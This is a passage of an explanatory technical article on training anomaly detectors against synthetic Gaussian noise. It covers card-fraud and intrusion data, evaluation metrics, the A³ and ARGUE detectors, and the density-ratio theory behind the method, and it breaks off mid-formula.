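# Training anomaly detectors against synthetic Gaussian outliers

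## Why anomaly detectors lack examples of anomalies

Anomaly detection is the automatic search for inputs that do not belong, such as a thief's purchase among ordinary card payments or a cracked part on a production line. A detector learns from normal data, the inputs it should accept, and must flag anomalies, which come from some other process. Here "normal" means ordinary, and "Gaussian" refers to the bell-shaped normal distribution. Most detectors give each input an anomaly score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that the operator chooses.

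Normal data are usually plentiful, but anomalies are scarce, and the most important ones may never have been observed. One remedy is to draw random points from a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, label them anomalous, and train an ordinary classifier to tell them from the real data. It is not obvious that this should work, because random points look nothing like real anomalies such as fraud.

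The public data set *creditcard* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, 2015) contains two days of payments by European cardholders from September 2013. Of the 284,807 transactions, 492 were frauds, or 0.17%. A detector that never flags anything would therefore be right 99.83% of the time but miss every fraud.

These data contain few frauds compared with ordinary payments, a problem called class imbalance. They also have class absence, meaning no examples at all of some types of fraud, because nobody happened to commit them in those two days or nobody had invented them yet. A known anomaly belongs to a type with labelled examples in training, while an unseen anomaly belongs to a type that training never included.

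The usual remedies for imbalance make the few examples count for more, so that a classifier can no longer do well in training by ignoring fraud. Reweighting raises the penalty for each misclassified fraud. In the card data, each fraud has to count about 578 times as much as an ordinary payment to give the two classes equal total weight. Oversampling adds copies of the frauds, or new points close to them. The best-known version, SMOTE, places each new point on the line between a known fraud and one of its nearest neighbours among the other frauds.

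But all the information still comes from the same 492 cases. If a type of fraud is missing from them, multiplying them by 578 doesn't add it, and points halfway between two known frauds are unlikely to match a scheme that works differently. Steinbuss and Böhm's (2020) survey, *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones*, leaves out SMOTE because SMOTE starts from genuine outliers and the survey covers what to do when there are none.

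In 1998 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, sponsored a test of intrusion detectors on a simulated military network. Some attacks were of types that had appeared in the training data, and others were new. According to Ghosh and Schwartzbard (1999), in *A Study in Using Neural Networks for Anomaly and Misuse Detection*, most systems caught the old attacks reliably. But the top three network-based systems caught only roughly 20% of new denial-of-service attacks, which try to make a machine unusable, and under 10% of new attacks that gain a local account from outside. This is not very surprising, because most of the systems worked by matching the signatures of known attacks. In two other categories, probing a network for weaknesses and seizing administrator rights from a local account, the systems did about as well on new attacks as on old ones, presumably because some new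 attacks resembled old ones closely enough.

Some factories damage their own products on purpose to create examples of anomalies. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026), in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, point out that some defects are hard to reproduce faithfully, and that anyone creating a defect must already know which defect to look for.

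### Learning with and without labels

Researchers classify detectors by the labels they need, but their terminology varies. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an unsupervised detector as one that learns only from unlabelled data, assuming that most of it is normal. In its terminology, a supervised detector has a label for every training example, and a semi-supervised detector has a large amount of unlabelled data plus a few labelled examples, which may include anomalies.

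Other authors say "semi-supervised" when the training set contains only normal data. Ruff and colleagues find this confusing because people rarely have a training set they know to be entirely clean, and a method that assumes one works in practice much like an unsupervised method. Wheat and colleagues instead call some of their detectors unsupervised, although they used labels to remove every faulty example from the training data and to tune the settings. They acknowledge that the word does not strictly fit.

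Training on synthetic outliers does not fit neatly into any one of these categories, because it needs no labelled anomalies but uses an ordinary supervised classifier. Steinbuss and Böhm describe it as casting an unsupervised task into a supervised one.

### Measuring a detector when anomalies are rare

When anomalies are rare, a detector that flags nothing still has high accuracy, so researchers rely on measures of how well the scores rank anomalies above normal data. Suppose a detector scores ten payments, two of them fraudulent, and ranks them from most to least suspicious as a fraud, an ordinary payment, the other fraud, then seven ordinary payments.

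AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal point. To compute it, compare every fraud with every ordinary payment and count how often the fraud scores higher:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the anomaly scores higher}}{\text{all anomaly–normal pairs}} = \frac{8 + 7}{2 \times 8} \approx 0.94$$

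Random scores give 0.5 on average.

Average precision (AP) is the mean of the precision values at each fraud in the list. The precision at a fraud is the share of frauds among the payments from the top of the list through that one. The first fraud is at rank one, with precision 1/1, and the second is at rank three, with precision 2/3, so AP is about 0.83.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate reaches 95%. If frauds are the positive class, the threshold must be low enough to catch both frauds. At that threshold the detector also flags one of the eight ordinary payments, so FPR95 is 12.5%. Some authors make normal data the positive class instead. The detector must then accept at least 95% of the ordinary payments, which here means all eight, and the false positives are the frauds it also accepts. It accepts one of the two, so FPR95 is 50%. The ranking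 is the same in both cases, so a reader who assumes the wrong convention will be off by a factor of four.

Replacing each ordinary payment with ten that have the same score makes fraud rarer. AUC stays at 0.94 and neither version of FPR95 changes, but AP drops from 0.83 to 0.58 because ten false alarms now come before the second fraud. The effect is much larger on the card data. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary payments produces about 2,840 false alarms over the two days, so even if it catches all 492 frauds, only about 15% of its alarms are correct. Such a detector can still have a good AUC. AP reveals the problem because it depends on the anomaly rate, but this also means that AP figures from data sets with different anomaly rates are not comparable.

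### How many examples are enough

Wheat and colleagues measured how a scarcity of anomalies affects 14 detectors, using simulated factory data whose true distributions they knew. Healthy products formed three Gaussian clusters, and faulty products formed roughly 200 small clusters around a sphere. One version of the data had two features and another had ten. The classes overlapped by design, so even an ideal detector based on both true distributions reaches an AUC of 0.99. If it is allowed to wrongly flag 1% of healthy products, it misses 7.4% of faulty ones in the two-feature version and 15% in the ten-feature version. In the main runs, the training sets held between 1,000 and 10,000 products, of which 0.5% were faulty, so the detectors had between about 5 and 50 faulty examples. The test set had about 41,000 products, half of them faulty.

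With ten features and five faulty examples, k nearest neighbours (kNN), one of the simplest methods, did best. It scores a product by its distance to its nearest neighbours among the healthy training examples, and its AUC lay between 0.954 and 0.975 in 95% of simulations. The AUC of the support vector machine, a standard supervised classifier, ranged from 0.355 to 0.922, at times well below chance. Its classes were reweighted to balance, but with so few faulty examples the weights had little to amplify.

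With fifty faulty examples in 10,000, the support vector machine's AUC rose to between 0.948 and 0.975, while kNN's barely changed. The best detector was now XGBOD, a semi-supervised method that passes the scores of unsupervised detectors to a supervised classifier. Its AUC was between 0.967 and 0.981.

Those runs added healthy and faulty examples together, so the researchers ran more simulations, with anomaly rates from 0.05% to 20%, to separate their effects. The number of faulty examples mattered, while extra healthy ones rarely had a statistically significant effect. With up to 30 faulty examples, detectors trained only on healthy data performed best in all but one combination of settings. With 50 or more, methods that used the labels always performed best, with supervised methods leading for two features and semi-supervised methods for ten.

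Scarce anomalies also make it hard to tell which detector is good. When the researchers chose the detector with the best AUC in cross-validation on 1,000 two-feature examples, its AUC on the test set was up to 48 percentage points lower.

By that count, a bank with 492 labelled frauds has plenty and should use them. But the simulated faults used for training and testing came from the same distribution. Fifty examples may therefore be enough to recognise more faults from the same source, but the simulation did not test faults from a new one. A small sample will also miss many of the 200 clusters, which may partly explain why supervised methods did so badly with five examples, though the benchmark mainly tests imbalance rather than the absence of some kinds of fault.

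### Stand-ins for the missing class

When real anomalies are absent, other data must serve as counterexamples. Ruff and colleagues distinguish artificial, auxiliary and true negative examples, and consider each kind more informative than the one before.

An artificial example, or synthetic outlier, is a generated point, and one drawn from a Gaussian distribution is a Gaussian outlier. Auxiliary outliers are real data from an unrelated source, such as pictures from a photo-sharing site for an image detector or Wikipedia articles for a text detector. Training with them is called outlier exposure. True negative examples are real anomalies, ideally verified by an expert. The three are in this order because random pixels carry no information about what images look like, whereas unrelated photographs do, and a verified anomaly is an example of what the detector should find. The review cites several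 studies in which even a few labelled anomalies greatly improved detection.

This ranking is plausible for single examples, though the review argues for it without testing the three kinds against each other. It also does not settle which kind to use. True anomalies may be very informative about their own type but much less so about the next type, and the simulated factory shows that a purely supervised classifier can do badly with five of them. Auxiliary outliers need a suitable source, which is easy to find for photographs but much harder for card payments, since another bank's records would also consist mostly of ordinary purchases. Synthetic outliers are individually the weakest, but they take almost no effort to generate, their number is unlimited, and they need not commit the detector to any particular type of anomaly. Steinbuss and Böhm treat that last property as an aim, holding that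 when the real outliers are unknown, the generated ones should assume as little about them as possible.

The idea predates the current terms for it. Bromley and Denker (1993), in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*, used rubbish to make a digit recogniser better at rejecting inputs. By 1999 Ghosh and Schwartzbard were training a neural network for intrusion detection with randomly generated behaviour as stand-ins for attacks. Two years later Fan, Miller and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Anomalies to Detect Unknown and Known Network Intrusions*, chose counterexamples much closer to the real data. They took a record of a normal network connection, changed the value of one feature at random, and labelled the result an anomaly. They made more of these near misses around rare values so that the learner would not draw its boundary too loosely there.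 A rule-learning program trained on normal connections and an equal number of near misses, with no attacks, caught 94% of the attack connections in data from the 1998 DARPA simulation. About 2% of its alarms were false, which Fan and colleagues call the false alarm rate, although it is a share of alarms and not of normal connections. Nearly all of the attack connections it caught were denial-of-service attacks, which dominated the test data. The program caught at least one instance of 17 of the 22 kinds of attack, and at least half the instances of 13. It caught 1.3% of the connections that probed the network for weaknesses.

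## The basic procedure: training against Gaussian noise

Generating Gaussian noise requires only two things from the normal data: the number of features and the range of each one. It doesn't require deciding which feature of a network record to change and how often, as Fan and colleagues had to do to make their near misses.

The procedure first scales every feature of the normal data to lie between 0 and 1. For each batch of normal examples, the program draws an equal number of random points with the same number of features, sampling each value independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. Normal examples get the label 0, Gaussian outliers get the label 1, and an ordinary classifier learns to predict the label. After training, the classifier's output for a new input is the anomaly score.

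```
lo, hi = minimum and maximum of each feature in the normal data
scale(x) = (x - lo) / (hi - lo)

for each batch X of normal training data:
    X = scale(X)
    Z = Gaussian noise, same shape as X, mean 0.5, st. dev. 1
    labels = 0 for every row of X, 1 for every row of Z
    adjust classifier to reduce
        binary_cross_entropy(labels, classifier(X and Z))

anomaly score of a new input x = classifier(scale(x))
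```

Scaling the features matters because the noise has a fixed spread. Without scaling, that noise would be far too narrow for a payment amount that runs into the thousands and far too wide for a feature that varies by hundredths. Drawing new noise for every batch keeps the classifier from memorising a fixed set of outliers.

Binary cross-entropy is the standard loss for a classifier with two classes. For a true label $y$ and an output $\hat y$ between 0 and 1, it is

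$$\ell(y, \hat y) = -\,y \ln \hat y - (1-y)\ln(1-\hat y).$$

If the classifier outputs 0.1, the loss is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$ for a normal payment and $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$ for a noise point, so training raises the output for the noise point.

The classifier is trained on equal numbers of normal inputs and noise samples, so its output reflects how dense each of them is near a given input. An output of 0.9 therefore does not mean a 90% chance of fraud. A suitable threshold might be the score that only 1% of held-out normal inputs exceed.

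The noise is also very easy to recognise. About 62% of its values fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and with ten features, only about one noise point in 15,000 has every value inside it. A classifier could do well in training by checking little more than whether each value is in range, but a thief's purchase of an ordinary amount would pass that check.

### Activation Anomaly Analysis

*Activation Anomaly Analysis* (Sperl, Schulze and Böttinger, 2020) introduces a detector called A³ that is trained with this kind of noise. Its classifier receives the activations of another neural network, which are the internal values that network computes while processing the input, rather than the input itself.

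The target network performs a task unrelated to anomaly detection. It is usually an autoencoder, which compresses an input through a narrow middle layer and then approximately reconstructs it. The researchers train it on normal data and then freeze its weights. They assume that an input unlike the training data will cause a recognisably different pattern of activations. The idea came from neural network testing methods that track which neurons an input activates.

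The anomaly network supplies the synthetic outliers. Despite its name, the default version is a random number generator with no trainable parameters. It draws each value from $\mathcal N(0.5, 1)$, the Gaussian distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1.

The alarm network is the classifier. For the card payments, the target's hidden layers have 50, 25, 10, 5, 10, 25 and 50 neurons, so the alarm network receives 175 activations per payment. It passes them through layers of 1,000, 500, 200 and 75 neurons to a single output between 0 and 1. The noise enters at the target's input, as a payment would, and the alarm network receives only the resulting activations.

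Write $h(x)$ for the target's activations on input $x$, $a$ for the alarm network and $\tilde x$ for a Gaussian outlier. The loss is then

$$L = \ell\big(y,\, a(h(x))\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(1,\, a(h(\tilde x))\big).$$

The first term covers a real training example, with $y = 0$ for normal data and $y = 1$ for a known anomaly. It is small when the alarm network gives normal examples low scores and known anomalies high ones. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, covers the noise, which always has the label 1. With $\lambda = 0$, the alarm network is an ordinary supervised classifier of activations. If there are no known anomalies, only the second term keeps the network from giving every input a score of 0.

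Training adjusts only the alarm network, because the target network's weights stay frozen. After training, the anomaly network is no longer needed, and the target and alarm networks together compute a score for each input.

### Results with known anomalies

The researchers tested A³ on five public data sets: the card payments from the previous section, handwritten digits (MNIST), handwritten letters (EMNIST) and two collections of network traffic (NSL-KDD and CSE-CIC-IDS2018). They trained with 5 to 100 known anomalies. Some tests contained only the types of anomaly seen in training, while others also included unseen types. They fixed minor bugs and repeated every experiment before publication, so early drafts contain different figures.

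The doctoral dissertation *Defending Neural Networks with Activation Analysis* (Sperl, 2023) compares A³ with four other detectors in a setting with 100 known anomalies. One is the autoencoder alone, with its reconstruction error as the anomaly score. Isolation forest splits the data at random and flags points that take few splits to separate from the rest. DAGMM combines an autoencoder with a mixture of Gaussian distributions. DevNet, the only one of the four that also uses the known anomalies, trains a network to push their scores away from those of normal data.

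The table gives some of the results, with AUC before the slash and AP after it.

| Normal data | Known anomalies | Unseen types in the test | A³ | DevNet | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Frauds | None | 0.97 / 0.77 | 0.97 / 0.77 | 0.97 / 0.54 |
| Digits 0–5 | 6, 7 | None | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.70 / 0.44 |
| Digits 0–5 | 6, 7 | 8, 9 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.72 / 0.63 |
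| Digits 4–9 | 0, 1 | None | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.39 / 0.25 |
| Digits 4–9 | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.64 / 0.62 |
| NSL-KDD traffic | Remote access, seizing administrator rights | None | 0.91 / 0.71 | 0.91 / 0.79 | 0.82 / 0.55 |
| NSL-KDD traffic | Remote access, seizing administrator rights | Denial of service, probing | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 traffic | Brute force, web, denial of service, infiltration | Botnet | 0.93 / 0.88 | 0.90 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.82 |

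Across all 17 experiments, A³'s AUC was between 0.88 and 1.00. It was higher than DevNet's in 13, equal in three and slightly lower in one. On the card payments, the detectors have similar AUCs, and even isolation forest reaches 0.97. But isolation forest's AP is only 0.14, compared with 0.77 for A³ and DevNet, so a bank using it would have to check far more false alarms.

The results for unseen anomalies are inflated because those tests also include the known types. AUC is an average over anomalies, so the AUC on the unseen types alone can be calculated. With digits 0–5 as normal data, A³ scores 0.99 on the known 6s and 7s and 0.88 on a roughly even mixture of 6s, 7s, 8s and 9s. Its AUC on the unseen 8s and 9s is therefore about $2 \times 0.88 - 0.99 = 0.77$. The same calculation gives about 0.70 for DevNet and 0.74 for the plain autoencoder. With digits 4–9 as normal data, A³ gets about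 0.84 on the unseen 2s and 3s, and the autoencoder gets about 0.89.

These figures are rough because they were calculated from rounded averages, but they suggest that A³ had little or no advantage over its target network's reconstruction error on digits absent from training, and that most of its lead came from the types it was trained on. Using both signals may help. Kozłowski, Ponikowski and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Convolutional Activation Anomaly Analysis for Anomaly Detection*, extended A³ by combining the alarm network's classification loss with the target's reconstruction error.

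On the network traffic, by contrast, A³'s AUC rises from 0.91 to 0.94 when the test adds denial-of-service and probing attacks that it was not trained on. The AUC of the autoencoder, which uses no labels, rises more, from 0.82 to 0.94. The added attacks seem easier to tell from normal traffic than the ones in training, so a good score on them is weak evidence that A³ is applying what it learned from the known attacks.

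### How much of this is due to the noise

In all 17 experiments, A³ was trained on known anomalies as well as noise, so a high score could come from either. Sperl also describes a version without the anomaly network, and in one set of runs trained it on every available anomaly of the known types instead of 100. When the known types were remote-access and administrator attacks, this version reached an AUC of 0.75 on the mixture of all four types of attack, compared with 0.94 for the version with noise and far fewer labels. But on the mixture of 6s, 7s, 8s and 9s, it did better than the version with noise, with 0.93 against 0.88.

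This comparison changes both the number of known anomalies and the noise, so it cannot separate their effects. The result for the network attacks is still encouraging, because it is hard to see why fewer labels would help. The noise may help by making the alarm network give high scores to anything far from normal traffic. Isolation forest and the autoencoder do something similar, and they also reached 0.94.

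The researchers also ran a small experiment with no known anomalies, but they replaced the Gaussian noise with outliers from a variational autoencoder. They had trained this network, which can generate new examples, to reconstruct the normal digits. With digits 0–5 as normal data, the detector reached an AUC of 0.97 on 6s and 7s and 0.91 when the test also included 8s and 9s. With digits 4–9 as normal data, the AUC was only 0.68 on 0s and 1s and 0.64 on 0s to 3s. A bank without labelled frauds could not rely on a method whose performance depends so heavily on which data are normal. Because a trained generator produced the outliers, even the good results are little evidence of how well plain Gaussian noise would work.

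### ARGUE: the same noise without labels

*Anomaly Detection by Recombining Gated Unsupervised Experts* (Schulze, Sperl and Böttinger, 2022) includes the missing test. It introduces ARGUE, a successor to A³ that draws its outliers from the same $\mathcal N(0.5, 1)$ distribution, and compares it with A³ on ten data sets, both with 100 known anomalies and with none.

With 100 known anomalies, A³ performed about as well as ARGUE, whose mean AUC was 0.92. With no known anomalies and only noise as counterexamples, A³'s mean AUC dropped to 0.62 and its mean AP was 0.48. A plain autoencoder had a mean AUC of 0.74. A³ beat it on one data set, tied on another and lost on the remaining eight. On MNIST, with digits 0–4 as normal data and 5–9 as anomalies, A³'s AUC was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

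In the runs without labels, the researchers also hid anomalies among the normal training data, making up 1% of it. That may explain part of A³'s drop, though the autoencoder was trained on the same contaminated data. The researchers included A³ to show what ARGUE's extra parts contribute, and they describe A³ as limited to settings with some known anomalies. Even so, the results are weak support for the basic procedure, because an alarm network trained only against noise usually did worse than measuring how badly an autoencoder reconstructs its input. *Double-Adversarial Activation Anomaly Detection* (Schulze, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) describes another method that needs no labels, in which adversarial autoencoders generate the counterexamples.

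ARGUE did much better with the same noise. Without any known anomalies, its mean AUC was again 0.92, and on MNIST it reached 0.98. ARGUE differs by dividing the normal data into clusters. A single encoder compresses every input, and each cluster has its own expert network, which learns to reconstruct that cluster's inputs from the compressed version. With digits 0–4 as normal data, for example, there is one expert per digit.

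An alarm network, shared by all the experts, turns the activations along each expert's path into an anomaly score $\hat y_j$. A gating network examines the encoder's activations and assigns each expert a weight $p_j$. It also assigns a weight $p_s$ to a short cut that leads directly to the output. The weights add up to 1, and the final score is

$$\hat y = \sum_j p_j\,\hat y_j + p_s.$$

If the gating network puts a weight of 0.9 on the short cut, the final score is at least 0.9, whatever the experts' paths produce. During training, normal examples have the label 0 and noise points have the label 1. The gating network must select the expert for the example's cluster if the example is normal, and the short cut if it is noise. Noise and real examples count equally in the loss, without the factor $\lambda$.

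The clusters give ARGUE information that A³ lacks. For four of the data sets, including MNIST, the clusters were the true classes of the normal data. For the other six, they came from an attribute already in the data, such as the protocol of a network connection or the day it was recorded. When a clustering algorithm found the clusters instead, ARGUE's mean AUC without known anomalies fell to 0.67, below that of the plain autoencoder. On EMNIST, with the letters N to Z as anomalies, ARGUE's AUC was 0.46 when the normal data consisted of a single letter and 0.77 with eight letters and eight experts.

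ARGUE and A³ used identical noise, so the gap between 0.62 and 0.92 must come from the clusters and the architecture that uses them. A bank could similarly group payments by merchant type, but no result here shows that those groups would work for detecting fraud.

ARGUE's short cut also shows something of what the gating network learned from the noise. Noise was supposed to activate the short cut in training, so real anomalies should have activated it too if the gating network treated them like noise. Schulze and colleagues checked this on MNIST. When training included known anomalies, the unfamiliar digits often went through the short cut. When noise was the only counterexample, they mostly went to one of the experts instead, and the alarm network had to flag them from the experts' activations.

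## Why a classifier trained on noise encloses the normal data

A classifier can separate most Gaussian noise from normal data by checking whether each value falls within its normal range, but some noise points fall within all of the ranges. To lower its loss further, the classifier has to compare how common normal points and noise points are at each location. Making that comparison as well as possible produces a boundary around the regions where normal data are dense.

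### The density ratio

Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of normal data at a point $x$, and $q(x)$ the density of the noise distribution. A share $s$ of the training points is normal, and the rest are noise. As before, normal points have label 0 and noise points have label 1.

Suppose a small neighbourhood contains 80 normal points and 20 noise points, so close together that the classifier gives them all the same output $\hat y$. Their average cross-entropy loss is

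$$-0.8\ln(1-\hat y) - 0.2\ln\hat y,$$

which is smallest at $\hat y = 0.2$. The best output is therefore the local share of noise. For any point it is

$$\hat y^*(x) = \frac{(1-s)\,q(x)}{s\,p(x) + (1-s)\,q(x)} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}.$$

This output depends on $x$ only through the density ratio $p(x)/q(x)$. It exceeds one half, so that the classifier flags the point, when

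$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} < \rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{1-s}{s}.$$

With equal numbers of normal and noise points, $\rho = 1$, and the classifier flags every place where noise is denser than normal data. With ten normal points for each noise point, $\rho = 0.1$, and it flags only places where noise is at least ten times as dense as normal data.

If the noise is uniform, $q$ is a constant, and the rule compares $p(x)$ with a fixed number. The classifier then accepts a density level set, the region where the density of normal data exceeds that number. Ruff and colleagues describe finding such a region as the general goal of anomaly detection. This goal rests on the assumption that normal data are concentrated in a small part of the space and anomalies are not.

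The noise has to cover the space because the classifier measures the density of normal data relative to the known density of the noise. It does not have to resemble real anomalies, since the derivation does not use them. For example, a payment may have an ordinary amount, time and merchant that almost never occur together. It passes every range check, but $p$ is close to zero at that point, so the ideal classifier flags it as long as some noise falls nearby. A fraudulent payment that looks just like a common purchase has a high density ratio, so the ideal classifier accepts it.

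### An example with two Gaussians

Suppose there is one feature, normal data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise is a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation 3. The density ratio is

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = 3\,e^{-4x^2/9}.$$

With equal numbers of normal and noise points, the boundary is where this ratio equals 1, at $x = \pm\sqrt{\tfrac94\ln 3} \approx \pm 1.57$. The classifier accepts everything between these two values and rejects 11.6% of normal data. It also accepts 40% of the noise, which is correct because normal data are denser than noise there.

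If normal points count ten times as much as noise points, the boundary moves to $\pm\sqrt{\tfrac94\ln 30} \approx \pm 2.77$. The classifier now rejects only 0.6% of normal data, but it misses anomalies between 1.57 and 2.77 in absolute value that it caught before.

The classifier trained on equal numbers can produce this second boundary without retraining. Its ideal score is 0.25 at the centre, 0.50 at 1.57, 0.91 at 2.77 and 0.998 at 4, so raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.91 has the same effect as the tenfold weighting. A threshold of 0.86 would reject exactly 1% of normal data. An operator can therefore set the threshold from the scores of held-out normal data, whatever mixture the classifier was trained on, provided the classifier is close to the ideal one.

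### The theorem

Fan and colleagues and others had trained classifiers on artificial anomalies as a rule of thumb. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, proved when it works. Let $A$ be the region that a classifier accepts and $A^*$ the ideal region, where $p/q > \rho$. The theorem connects two kinds of error:

$$R(A) = s\,\Pr_{\text{normal}}(x \notin A) + (1-s)\,\Pr_{\text{noise}}(x \in A),$$

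$$S(A) = \Pr_{\text{noise}}(x \text{ lies in exactly one of } A \text{ and } A^*).$$

$R$ is the ordinary classification error, and its lowest possible value is $R^* = R(A^*)$. $S$ measures how much of the space is on the wrong side of the boundary. For any sequence of accepted regions $A_1, A_2, \dots$,

$$S(A_n) \to 0 \quad\text{if and only if}\quad R(A_n) \to R^*.$$

In other words, a classifier that gets ever closer to the lowest possible error at telling normal data from noise also gets ever closer to the right region. The reason is visible in the formula for the excess error,

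$$R(A) - R^* = \int_{A \,\triangle\, A^*} \big|\,s\,p(x) - (1-s)\,q(x)\,\big|\,dx,$$

where the integral covers the misplaced points, those in exactly one of the two regions. The integrand is zero only where the density ratio is exactly $\rho$, so misplacing any other part of the space raises the error.

The theorem assumes that the noise distribution is known and can produce points wherever normal data can occur. The share of normal data must match the chosen threshold, $s = 1/(1+\rho)$. Points with a density ratio of exactly $\rho$ must have zero probability under the noise, because accepting or flagging them would give the same classification error. The normal data can have any number of clusters of any shape.

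Steinwart and colleagues also proved that one practical classifier, a support vector machine with a flexible kernel such as a Gaussian, reaches the ideal region. When it is trained with suitable settings on equal numbers of normal and noise points from a bounded space, its error approaches $R^*$ as the number of points grows. They warn that this justification covers only noise from the chosen distribution with matching weights, and that other ways of generating outliers may perform badly.

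$R$ can be estimated from held-out normal data and fresh noise, without any anomalies. The researchers used this estimate, with uniform noise, to compare detectors on 16 months of one computer's outgoing network traffic, summarised hourly in 12 features. Their support vector machine had nearly the same error as a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the traffic. For almost every value of $\rho$, both had much lower error than a single Gaussian or a one-class support vector machine, which learns from normal data alone. However, the comparison used uniform random points as anomalies and included no known attacks.

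Steinwart and colleagues state this limit explicitly. In their framework, the noise distribution and $\rho$ together define what counts as an anomaly, so a detector can have an error very close to $R^*$ and still do poorly at finding events that somebody would label as attacks.

Even uniform noise requires a choice of scale. Suppose payments range from $1 to $10,000. Noise that is uniform in dollars puts 90% of its points above $1,000, while noise that is uniform in the logarithm of the amount puts 25% there. At $5,000 the dollar-uniform noise is almost five times as dense, so a classifier trained on it flags large payments more readily. Neither scale is wrong, but a bank that converts amounts to logarithms before adding uniform noise changes its definition of an anomaly.

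### How Gaussian noise differs from uniform noise

With Gaussian noise, the ratio of the normal data's density to the noise density is constant along the boundary, but the density of normal data itself may vary. In the example with two Gaussians, this ratio falls steadily on both sides of the centre, as the density of normal data does, so both kinds of noise produce a single interval around zero.

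Normal data with heavier tails are a different matter. Suppose they follow a Laplace distribution of scale 1, whose density $\tfrac12 e^{-|x|}$ has a sharp peak and falls more slowly than a Gaussian far from the centre. With the same noise of standard deviation 3, the ratio is

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \frac{3\sqrt{2\pi}}{2}\;e^{\,x^2/18 - |x|}.$$

The $x^2$ term eventually outweighs $|x|$, so the ratio falls at first and then rises without limit. With equal numbers of normal and noise points, the ideal classifier accepts points within about ±1.44, flags points from there to about ±16.6, and accepts everything farther out, where normal data are extremely rare but Gaussian noise is even rarer.

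The ranking goes wrong well before that, because the score peaks at ±9 and a point at 12 gets the same score as a point at 6. Giving more weight to normal data makes the problem worse. When normal data is weighted 10 to 1, the classifier accepts everything beyond about ±13, and at 24 to 1 it accepts every point on the line. Uniform noise would avoid the problem within its range, because its density does not fall towards the edges.

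A classifier trained on real samples would probably never learn the outer boundary. Only about one normal point in 16 million and one noise point in 30 million fall beyond ±16.6, so its output there would depend on how it extrapolates.

The standard recipe also places the second boundary far from the data, because it sets the standard deviation of the noise to the whole observed range of each feature. For 10,000 Laplace points, that standard deviation would be about 18 on the original scale, and the second boundary would lie beyond ±600. The danger is greater with narrower noise, such as a Gaussian only a little wider than the bulk of the data.

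With few features, the recipe's noise is close to uniform inside the observed range. For one feature, its density at either end of the range is 88% of its density in the middle. These factors multiply, so with ten features the density in a corner, where every feature is at its minimum or maximum, is only 29% of the density at the centre. The classifier therefore accepts normal data in the corners at less than a third of the density it requires at the centre. A more serious problem in high dimensions is that the noise leaves most of the space empty.

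### An opponent who chooses the anomalies

The derivation explains what uniform noise does, but not why a detector should flag sparse regions. El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010), in *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, used game theory to look for a reason. In their game, a detector may reject at most a share $\delta$ of normal data, and an opponent then chooses the distribution of anomalies to get as many as possible past it.

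If the opponent knows the detector's rule and can choose any distribution, it can always present a point that the detector accepts, so a detector with a fixed rule catches nothing. A detector that rejects each input at random with probability $\delta$ catches a share $\delta$ of the anomalies, which is no better than guessing.

The outcome depends on how the opponent is restricted. Suppose a detector can reject only one of two regions that are equally common in normal data, one dense and the other spread over a larger volume. El-Yaniv and Nisenson assume, roughly, that whenever the opponent could concentrate on the dense region, a matching attack could concentrate at least as strongly on the sparse one. A detector that rejects the dense region is open to that matching attack, so in the worst case it does no better than a detector that rejects the sparse region. Repeating the comparison across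 the space shows that rejecting the lowest-density regions is the best fixed rule.

Detectors that make some decisions at random can do even better. In simulations where the opponent's distribution had to differ from the normal one by a minimum amount, they usually missed significantly fewer anomalies in the worst case than deterministic ones.

The assumption fails if the opponent has to imitate normal behaviour. In one of El-Yaniv and Nisenson's examples, three events make up 6%, 9% and 85% of normal activity, and the detector may reject at most 10% of it, so it can reject the first event or the second but not both. If an intruder produces the three events 1%, 2% and 97% of the time, rejecting the rarest event catches 1% of the intrusions, while rejecting the second catches 2%. El-Yaniv and Nisenson point out that an intruder who has spied on a legitimate user may stick to common actions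 even more closely than the user does.

The argument therefore supports uniform noise when the data lie in a bounded space and anomalies can appear in sparse regions at least as easily as in dense ones. This is plausible for an attacker who cannot observe normal traffic, but much less so for a thief who studies a cardholder's habits. Machine faults involve no opponent, so for them the result is only a reason for caution when nothing is known about which faults will occur.

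El-Yaniv and Nisenson also showed that non-uniform noise also works if the ratio of noise to normal data is higher where normal data are sparser. The example with two Gaussians meets this condition, but the Laplace example breaks it beyond ±9. For data without natural limits, they propose dividing the space into a grid that gets finer as the amount of data grows, drawing uniform noise only in cells that contain normal training points, and rejecting every input that falls in an empty cell. This confines the classifier to the part of the space where it has examples of both classes.

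### Samples and flexibility

The theorem by Steinwart and colleagues applies to any classifier whose error approaches the minimum, but says nothing about how fast a neural network gets there. Zhou, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks*, proved a rate. They assume that all data lie in the unit cube and that the share of normal data varies smoothly from place to place. They also assume that few points have a density ratio close to the threshold. Under these conditions, with high probability, a suitable network satisfies

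$$S \le C\, m^{-\frac{\alpha k}{d + \alpha(k+2)}}$$

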